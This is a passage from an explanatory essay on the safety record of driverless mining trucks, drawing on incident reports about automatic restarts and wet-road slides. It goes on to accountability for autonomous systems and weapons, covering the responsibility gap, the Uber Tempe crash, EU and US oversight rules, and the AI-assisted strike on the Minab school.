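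A mine that brings in driverless trucks also puts up gates, fits GPS to every vehicle, gives drivers a live map and retrains them. Some of these changes would probably prevent collisions even if every truck kept its driver. The fairest comparison would be with staffed trucks that have the same tracking and automatic braking, but none of the three figures is based on that comparison.

Differences in recording could bias the results in either direction. Driverless trucks log near-misses that a human driver might not report. In one Western Australian case, the driver of a light vehicle never reported passing less than ten metres in front of a driverless truck, but replays showed it. Staffed mines may therefore have more near-misses than their records suggest, which would make the true advantage of driverless trucks larger.

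Independent confirmation is scarce. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, a doctoral thesis from Curtin University, was the first study of its kind when it appeared in 2020. *A Simulation-Based Risk Assessment Model for Comparative Analysis of Collisions* (2025) offers little support for the companies because its simulation assumes that driverless trucks have 99% fewer accidents. Its finding that collisions are about 92% less likely with a fully driverless fleet than with a staffed one mostly reflects that assumption.

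Even so, the reported differences are so large that the comparisons would have to be badly wrong for driverless trucks to cause more collisions. The size of the fall in total harm is less certain, because a collision between two empty trucks counts the same as a truck hitting a person.

### Wet roads and crossed paths

Western Australia's regulator published summaries of 53 incidents involving driverless haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found that the most common kind, with 18 cases, began when a staffed vehicle entered the road a driverless truck was about to use. The vehicles collided in seven of the 18.

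Another ten incidents involved trucks losing their grip on wet roads. Mines spray their roads to keep the dust down, and one truck slid on an overwatered ramp. An engineering analysis found that the truck had operated as designed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that braking hard during a slide may not have been the best response. An experienced driver might have noticed the shine on the ramp and slowed down beforehand, and a mine loses that kind of unprompted noticing when it removes its drivers.

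Slides are still common. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) for 22 to 28 December lists five, all by empty trucks that ended up in the oncoming lane, one after sliding about 123 metres. In the same week a staffed truck slid into another truck, and first-aiders assessed one of the operators for a back injury. With nobody in the cab, a slide is much less likely to hurt anyone, unless a staffed vehicle is coming the other way. In June 2026 the Government of British Columbia reported that a driverless truck had slid and spun right round beside a grader, a machine that levels roads.

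### Report 226: a junction that existed only on the map

*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a collision on a night shift in August 2014.

1. The mine released a new junction and turning loop for use in the control system. Nobody marked the junction on the ground or told drivers what it was for.
2. A controller sent a driverless truck to turn right at the junction and loop round to an excavator.
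3. A water cart with a driver was coming the other way. It had a screen that showed where the truck was going, but the driver was not fully aware of the truck's route.
4. The truck turned across the water cart's path, and the driver tried to avoid it.
5. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour and could not stop in time.

The driver had minor injuries. A truck at that speed needs about 26 metres to stop, assuming the same brakes as in the earlier ore truck example, so its sensors offer little protection against a vehicle already within that distance.

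The decisive mistake came earlier, when somebody released the junction on the map before workers had marked it on the road. Nobody drove carelessly. A human truck driver might have seen the cart's lights and waited, but human drivers also fail to give way. Safe To Work's *Road rules reinforced after haul truck near miss* describes two staffed trucks that stopped about four metres apart at a junction in New South Wales after one driver ignored the mine's road rules.

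The screen is a weak safeguard because the driver has to read it while driving. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe one driver who checked the display and misread where the truck was, and another who lost track of the road while looking at a screen mounted between the front seats. Better-designed screens would help, although installing a signpost would have cost less.

### Report 286: stopped trucks that drove away

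WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a near-miss in December 2019 in which danger arose after the trucks had stopped as they should have.

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and several vehicles lost their connection.
2. Two driverless trucks nearby came to a stop.
3. Staff believed that the trucks had lost their own connections and could not restart. They sent two workers to drive them away by hand.
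4. The trucks were in fact still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles near them had dropped off the network, and the software was holding the trucks clear of those vehicles' bubbles.
5. Staff had the disconnected vehicles deactivated one by one. When the last one went, so did its bubble, and nothing was holding the trucks any longer.
6. The trucks returned to their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward, just as the workers were about to board.

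One worker got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

A stopped truck is safe only if it will stay stopped. These two were in what the manufacturer calls exception mode, which ends automatically when its cause disappears. Workers should approach a truck only when it is suspended. Lights on the trucks showed their mode, but the workers didn't look at them, and WorkSafe WA thinks earlier network faults may have made them less wary. The trucks' sensors didn't detect a person about to climb aboard.

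The person who deactivated the last vehicle also unknowingly overrode a safety control. From the control room, this must have looked like routine cleanup after a network fault.

### The danger of automatic restarts

A similar restart caused a collision at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland in August 2023. The network went down, and an excavator operator lowered the bucket and got out. The connection came back while the operator was returning to the cab, and a driverless truck began to reverse. The operator couldn't move the excavator's arm in time, and the truck hit it. Nobody was hurt. The chief inspector told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects, and a union representative replied that no vehicle should operate while a worker is on the ground nearby (*Implications of an autonomous truck incident*).

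In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe a 2015 death at a water-bottling company in Washington State. A driverless forklift had stopped and sounded an alarm because something was in its way. Investigators believe that a 45-year-old dock coordinator bent down to pull a piece of plastic off the forks without first pressing the emergency stop. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed its job, and the raised forks came down and crushed him.

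In each case the machine resumed because the condition that had stopped it had ended, even though the people who came to deal with the problem were still there. An obvious remedy is to keep the machine stopped until someone at the scene confirms that everyone is clear.

Requiring a person to go out and release the truck after every stop would reduce safety as well as output, because more workers would have to drive and walk around the haul roads. Driverless trucks stop often, and the BBC's reporter saw some halted just by a rough road. A better compromise might be automatic restarts for brief stops and a locked stop as soon as the mine sends anyone out. WorkSafe WA also asks mines to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control, which would save workers from climbing into the cab.

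### Who is still exposed

Driverless trucks protect the people who used to drive them. In October 2025 an American miner died when his haul truck went over the bank at the edge of the road and into a flooded pit, according to *October 28, 2025 Fatality* (2025) from MSHA, the US mine safety regulator. MSHA's *Fatality Alert* (2026) reports that another haul truck operator died in July in a collision with a second truck. Neither man would have died that way if his truck had been driverless. No one was aboard the driverless trucks involved in two other accidents. In Western Australia, lightning struck one and made a tyre explode. In British Columbia this spring, a shovel's loaded bucket fell into the other and lifted its front about 1.5 metres off the ground, the Government of British Columbia reported.

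People in smaller vehicles benefit less from driverless haul trucks. Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026) reports a collision between a haul truck and a pickup at the Peak Downs mine on 24 July. The pickup's passenger died and its driver went to hospital, while the truck's driver was unhurt. Automating the truck would have saved the passenger only if the software had avoided the collision. Driverless haul trucks also don't prevent rollovers that involve only a light vehicle. Such rollovers recently caused one death and several serious injuries at Western Australian mines, according to WorkSafe WA's *Consistent contributors to light-vehicle rollovers*.

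Some drivers may take more risks around trucks they expect to stop. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think this is the most likely explanation for why the light vehicle crossed in front of a truck without reporting it. The truck stopped, but on a wet road it might have slid into the vehicle.

Excavator operators remain in the pit because no manufacturer has successfully automated loading. Fitters, refuellers and rescue crews still have to approach the trucks, often when something has gone wrong. In the December week in British Columbia, a worker who lubricates trucks boarded a driverless one without the required protection. The Government of British Columbia reports that mine rescue put out an engine fire on a loaded driverless truck in February 2026. No driver had to escape from the cab, but rescuers still had to approach the burning truck.

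Recovery crews face the same problem on the railways that serve the mines. In May 2024 one of Rio Tinto's driverless trains ran into the back of a broken-down train. Workers repairing the other end got clear before the impact. Rio Tinto stressed that no one was near the collision, but the union called this untrue in AMSJ's *Rescuers narrowly escaped autonomous accident says industry*. If a company and a union can't agree on whether anyone was present, a count of "incidents with people nearby" will depend heavily on who compiles it.

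Remote control doesn't protect an operator who stays next to the machine, as accidents with demolition robots show. Schoonover and colleagues describe a worker who wore the controls at his waist and bumped them against the robot while moving its power cable. The robot moved and pinned him to a wall. Another operator was standing in a tight space between a robot and the side of an excavation when the machine shifted and crushed his foot. Nobody knows how common such injuries are, because American injury records have no standard code for robots.

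Controllers are safe from the trucks, but their work can still strain them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote research in several control rooms where controllers often worked beyond their 12-hour shifts, sometimes for six hours without a break. Mines have struggled to recruit and keep controllers, which leaves those who remain with more to do. Former drivers, however, no longer breathe dust or sit through years of vibration, a benefit that accident records don't include.

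### Measuring harm to everyone

The remaining danger falls on many different people, so a fair comparison has to count harm to all of them and divide it by the amount of work done. The choice of divisor matters. In this invented example, a mine replaces its drivers and moves 15% more ore. The 15% is Rio Tinto's estimate of its own productivity gain.

| In one year | With drivers | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
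| Ore moved, in millions of tonnes | 20 | 23 |
| Hours worked by truck drivers | 400,000 | 0 |
| Hours worked by everyone else | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Injuries to truck drivers | 6 | 0 |
| Injuries to everyone else | 4 | 5 |
| **Injuries per million tonnes** | **0.50** | **0.22** |
| **Injuries per million hours** | **10.0** | **8.3** |
| **Injuries per million hours, without truck drivers** | **6.7** | **8.3** |

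The company could truthfully announce that injuries to truck drivers had fallen by 100%. Total injuries fell by half, and injuries per tonne fell by 57%. Injuries per hour worked fell by only 17%, because the drivers' hours were also eliminated. Among the people who still work at the mine, injuries per hour rose by 25%.

Harm per tonne is the best single measure of whether the mine now does less damage for the same output, and the closest to the break-even formula's comparison of lives saved and lost. But it can hide a transfer of risk. Simpson and Müller would want to see the last row too, because a refueller could fairly object to a system that makes her job more dangerous to make someone else's safer. Tonnes also need adjusting for distance, because a truck that carries ore ten kilometres meets more traffic than one that carries it two.

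Deaths are too rare for one mine to provide a useful rate. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that 78 driverless trucks at Roy Hill, an Australian iron ore mine, have moved more than 500 million tonnes. Even if nobody had died in that time, a statistician could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about three deaths per 500 million tonnes. Regulators would have to pool data from many mines and count serious injuries too. Langford suggests that mines also track how often people recover a machine by hand and how often staffed vehicles cross a driverless truck's path, which would show how exposed people still are without waiting for someone to get hurt.

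Each January, every mine in British Columbia already has to report its total hours worked, lost-time injuries, medical treatments and days lost. If the province also required mines to report the tonnes moved by staffed and driverless trucks, and which kind of truck, if any, was involved in each injury, it could compare injuries per tonne without relying on a company's presentation to investors.

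## Who is accountable for an unattended system?

A regulator can tell from injuries per tonne whether driverless trucks do less harm overall, but not who should be held accountable for the injuries that remain. When a driverless truck turned across the path of a water cart in Western Australia in 2014, there was no truck driver to question, and the controller who had sent the truck round a new loop was relying on a map that someone else had released.

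People who ask who was accountable for that collision could mean four things. They may want to know who was morally at fault. If the injured driver wants somebody to pay for his treatment, he is asking about legal liability, which a company can have without having done anything wrong. A regulator who asks why the junction was on the map but not on the ground wants an explanation. The drivers on the next shift mainly need someone with the power to correct the problem, by closing the junction or changing how the mine releases new ones.

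A company can be liable for an accident even when no one is found criminally to blame, as happened after Fukushima. Japanese law makes the owner of a nuclear plant compensate victims whether or not it was at fault, and TEPCO has paid more than 10 trillion yen. Courts acquitted three former TEPCO executives of negligence, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2025. Many residents think the acquittals were wrong, but their compensation didn't depend on a conviction.

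### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap*, published in 2004, that learning machines would do some harm for which nobody could fairly take the blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she controls it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to change that.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. If it breaks in normal use, the manufacturer is responsible, and if the operator ignores the manual, she is.
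3. A machine that keeps learning while it works changes its own rules, so in time neither of them can predict what it will do.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm it causes.

Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines or accept a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility can't fill.

The third step applies to fewer machines than it seems to. A company can train a neural network, freeze it and use only the tested version, although even a frozen network can surprise its designers. The first step is more doubtful, because it makes blame depend on very detailed foresight. A mine manager can't predict which rock will fall on which day, but she is still to blame if she sends people under loose rock without roof support. Someone who deploys an unpredictable machine can similarly know that it is unpredictable, roughly how often it fails and what it might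 hit. That knowledge seems enough for blame when the danger is serious, but not when the machine fails in a way nobody had reason to expect, so some of Matthias's gap remains.

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* in 2007. In his example, which Simpson and Müller quote, an aircraft directed by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. If a human pilot did this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow asked whom the court should try instead, and ruled out three candidates.

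- The programmer built the weapon to learn and adapt. If she succeeded, she can no longer predict or control what it does.
- The commander is like an officer whose subordinate disobeys. She answers for her orders, but not for what the subordinate does against them. An artillery shell is different because it makes no choices of its own.
- The machine can't be a target of punishment unless it can suffer or have its desires frustrated. If it could, its life would matter too, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would save nothing morally.

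Sparrow held that the laws of war require somebody to be responsible for each killing. He concluded that armies should not use a weapon that will routinely kill people without anyone being responsible.

### Responsibility for sending the machine

Few people would dispute that punishing today's machines is pointless. Simpson and Müller mainly attack what Sparrow says about the commander. Sparrow had compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can act for themselves but are too immature to take full blame. Simpson and Müller reply that the adults who arm such children are plainly responsible for the killings, as Joseph Kony was when his Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. In a milder example, an adult who gives a learner the car keys and lets her drive off alone is still responsible, even though she can nearly drive.

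The comparison is convincing for a commander who knows what she is sending. It is less convincing if the manufacturer misled her or the army didn't train her, as with the overconfident commanders in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of a weapon that fails the tracing condition. In that case, the blame should move to whoever gave her the weapon. The programmer is also partly to blame for choosing to build an unpredictable weapon and offer it for use among civilians.

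Simpson and Müller think a narrower gap does exist, and explain it with a bridge that has a posted limit of 5 tons.

| Why the bridge collapses | Who is to blame |
|---|---|
| Somebody drives a 7-ton truck across it | The driver |
| The engineer used too much sand in the concrete | The engineer, and probably the inspector |
| The engineer met the legal standard, with no reason to think it was too low | Probably the public authorities |
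| Rain that comes once in 300 years pushes over the piers | Possibly nobody |

In the last case, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to build for such a flood could do more good elsewhere. Likewise, if the best achievable standard allowed a weapon to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants, a force that attacked 1,000 combatants might also attack ten civilians without anyone being to blame. Using the weapon would be permissible only if it also passed Simpson and Müller's fairness test, which compares the danger to civilians with that from an all-human force.

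The relatives of those ten people would probably find this hard to accept. Simpson and Müller's partial answer is that someone can owe compensation without being blameworthy. A company may be right to sell a malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate, because it protects many more, and still have to pay the few. Liability can therefore cover deaths for which no one is to blame.

The reply defeats most of Sparrow's argument, but it makes many people responsible, from engineers and inspectors to commanders and politicians. Riesen considered this spreading of guilt an advantage of autonomous weapons. But each person can blame the others, and an investigator under pressure may blame whoever was nearest the controls.

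### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that human operators can similarly protect the reputation of an automated system and its makers. When the system fails, the operators take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island, where the operators took much of the early blame although their instruments had misled them.

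Sparrow worried that there would be nobody to blame, while Elish worried that people would blame the wrong person. An employer can cause both problems by hiring a supervisor who has no real power to intervene. The supervisor's name is on the paperwork, so nobody looks for the people whose decisions mattered.

The best-known test of who is accountable for an autonomous system came in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the car did something dangerous. She also had to monitor the car's screen and label events for Uber's engineers, which had once been a second employee's job.

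The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the immediate cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of its drivers, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing causes. It also described design choices that Vasquez had no part in. Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, as Herzberg was. Once the software did recognize an emergency, it delayed braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car's warning sounded about a fifth of a second before the impact.

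Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because she had a brake pedal and an attentive driver would probably have had time to use it. The case still fits Elish's argument about moral crumple zones, though imperfectly, because none of Uber's managers had to defend their own decisions in a criminal court. They had switched off the factory-fitted emergency braking, approved the one-second delay and left one person to watch a car that rarely needed her.

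The supervisor in the ore truck example would be a clearer case, because she could not have stopped the truck in time. If it had gone over the edge, blaming her would have been wrong. After a real accident, investigators could compare the time a trained person needs to respond with the time the supervisor had. If nobody could have intervened in time, the fault probably lies with whoever decided to rely on the supervisor.

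### What the law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most detailed general law on human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including software that helps to keep road traffic and supplies of water, gas and electricity safe. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

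1. understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
2. remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
3. interpret that output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
5. interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Another article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together the two articles cover most of what Sætren thought an operator needs. They are vaguest about time, since Article 14 doesn't specify how many seconds a supervisor should have or how many machines she may oversee. A company could give the ore truck's supervisor a stop button and good training, and she would still be too late. A regulator could object that such oversight isn't "effective", but companies can only guess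 how strictly regulators and courts will interpret that word until they have decided some cases.

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, so Article 14 will not apply to weapons used only by the military.

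In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, and it asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without requiring a human in the loop. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews when the need is urgent. The directive also makes the people who authorize, direct or operate a weapon responsible for using it with care and within the laws of war. This is close to Simpson and Müller's view, since a commander can't excuse herself by saying that the weapon chose the target.

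The definition leaves out software that recommends targets for people to attack. Such software can influence who dies as much as an autonomous weapon does, but it doesn't need the senior review because a person still gives the order.

International commitments are much vaguer. In 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump said the two countries needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China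 leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

Even if it were written down, Bessent's version would require little, because an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is involved in the decision. The US military could probably say truthfully that it met this standard when it bombed a school nine months earlier.

### The school in Minab

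On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156, including 120 children, though other counts range from about 150 to 182. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Pentagon used the software to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *Pentagon probes AI role after US strike on Iranian school*, from the news aggregator Particle News, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, insisted that humans had approved the strike.

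There is strong evidence about who hit the school and why. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. ProPublica reports that the open-source investigators Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. Iran has no Tomahawks. Israel denied any role, and two of its officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had checked the target with Israeli forces beforehand.

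A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the missile's "intended point of impact", according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The building was reportedly targeted because a US intelligence database still listed it as part of the Revolutionary Guard base next door, although the two had been separate for years. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a satellite image from the previous December that shows the school behind its own wall, with people in front of it.

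*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an analyst had apparently spotted the changes as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database, so the correction never reached the people choosing targets. Machines are supposed to be bad at noticing such changes, and a person did notice them, but that was useless without a way to stop the strike.

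The role of AI is the main factual dispute. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that the base was probably on a list of targets that people had compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally have rechecked it in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack, and could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had. An internet search might also have revealed the school.

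Later reports give AI a larger role. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), the Pentagon's investigation found that AI-assisted targeting and outdated intelligence both contributed to the strike. Erfan adds that Maven had cut hours of work to minutes and that some military staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent information, but it didn't flag Minab. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a feature that looks for such inconsistencies.

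These accounts are compatible. People made the false entry, and software may have made other people less likely to catch it, both by speeding up the work and by giving them the impression that something else was checking. At 1,000 targets a day, ten review teams working round the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each target. That figure is illustrative, because much of the review took place before the war. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review a target.

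Staffing probably mattered too. Erfan reports that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90%, and the team at Cooper's command had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-protection official reviewed the Minab site. Like Uber's decision to put one person in each car, these cuts removed a check well before anyone needed it, and the officer who approved the strike probably had no say in them.

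The legal dispute is about how serious the failure was. The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that the State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence broke the laws of war and was more than a "blameless mistake". None of these findings binds the United States.

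The Pentagon has still not published its own findings. Investigators gave them to Cooper's command in April, according to KEYT. An official blamed the later delay on the need to investigate further, since the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported on pressure from Congress in July. Crust News, a partisan outlet relaying Bloomberg, reported in October that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the 3 November elections. O'Connor found it still unreleased on 26 November.

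After a US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 people, the Pentagon published a redacted report within seven months and disciplined 16 people, although it charged nobody with a crime. Nine months after Minab, the public still doesn't know who approved the strike, what that person saw or how long the review took. Such questions should be easier to answer when a human made the decision than when a machine did, but only if the institution is willing to answer them. When the report appears, it could also shift blame onto the approving officer from the people who ran the database and cut the staff.

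### Measures that close the gaps

Five measures could make it easier to hold somebody accountable for an unattended system. Each deals mainly with one or two of the four kinds of accountability.

| Measure | What it involves | What it mainly secures |
|---|---|---|
| Named authority | One person approves each deployment and can end it | Blame and correction |
| Recorded limits of use | Written conditions in which the machine may run | Blame |
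| Tamper-resistant logs | A lasting record of what the machine and its supervisor did | Explanation |
| Incident reporting | Prompt reports of accidents and near-misses to an outside body | Explanation and correction |
| Strict liability with insurance | Compensation without proof of fault | Liability |

If a named person must approve the system, Sparrow's question of who is responsible is settled in advance, because she accepts the machine's known risks when she approves it. She needs the power to refuse and enough information to know when she should, or she becomes another crumple zone, blamed for failures she could not prevent. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, one model for this, requires a company to answer for how an approved self-driving car drives. It also protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the car is driving itself.

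Recorded limits serve the same purpose as the 5-ton sign on the bridge. For a driverless truck, they might cover speed, rain, the number of trucks per supervisor and the response time the designers assumed. If someone sends the truck out in conditions the limits rule out, that person is probably at fault. If the truck fails within its limits, investigators should start with the designers. Data can also have limits, such as an expiry date. If the Minab entry had expired unless someone rechecked it each year, neglect would have taken the school off the target list instead of keeping it there. This would be a kind of fail-safe, though reviewers who are short of time might renew old entries without checking them.

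Tamper-resistant logs make it hard to alter the record afterwards. In a common design, each entry contains a short code computed from the entry before it. If somebody alters entry 56, its code no longer matches the one stored in entry 57, and repairing that breaks the match with entry 58. A company that controls the whole log could still recompute every later code, so it should regularly send the latest one to a regulator or insurer. The log also has to cover the human side, including what was on the supervisor's screen and when each alarm sounded, so that investigators can work out whether she had time to act. Logs are less help in explaining why a neural network made a particular choice.

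Incident reports let other people learn from the logs. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, makers will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten if someone may have died. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. Checking is harder if people expect to be punished for what they report. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, so regulators waive some penalties to get more information. That seems worthwhile for near-misses but not for a strike that kills 120 children.

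Strict liability makes whoever deploys the machine pay for the harm it does, even if nobody was at fault. It covers deaths for which, on Simpson and Müller's argument, nobody is to blame, and it can also make companies more careful. Suppose a sensor costs $200,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 million accident from 10% to 4%. The sensor is worth buying because it prevents $300,000 of expected harm a year. But if victims have to prove fault and only a third of them succeed, it saves the company only $100,000 a year in expected compensation, so the company has a financial reason to leave it out. Compulsory insurance ensures that a small company's victims get paid, and gives the insurer a reason to ask for logs and recorded limits before setting a price.

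European law is moving partly in this direction. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new product liability directive that treats software as a product. An injured person must show that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Countries can still let makers escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, so a small version of Matthias's gap remains.

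None of this helps the families in Minab. US law bars nearly all claims against the government over combat or over injuries abroad. The military can make voluntary payments to civilians it has harmed, but it would presumably first have to acknowledge that its missiles hit the school.
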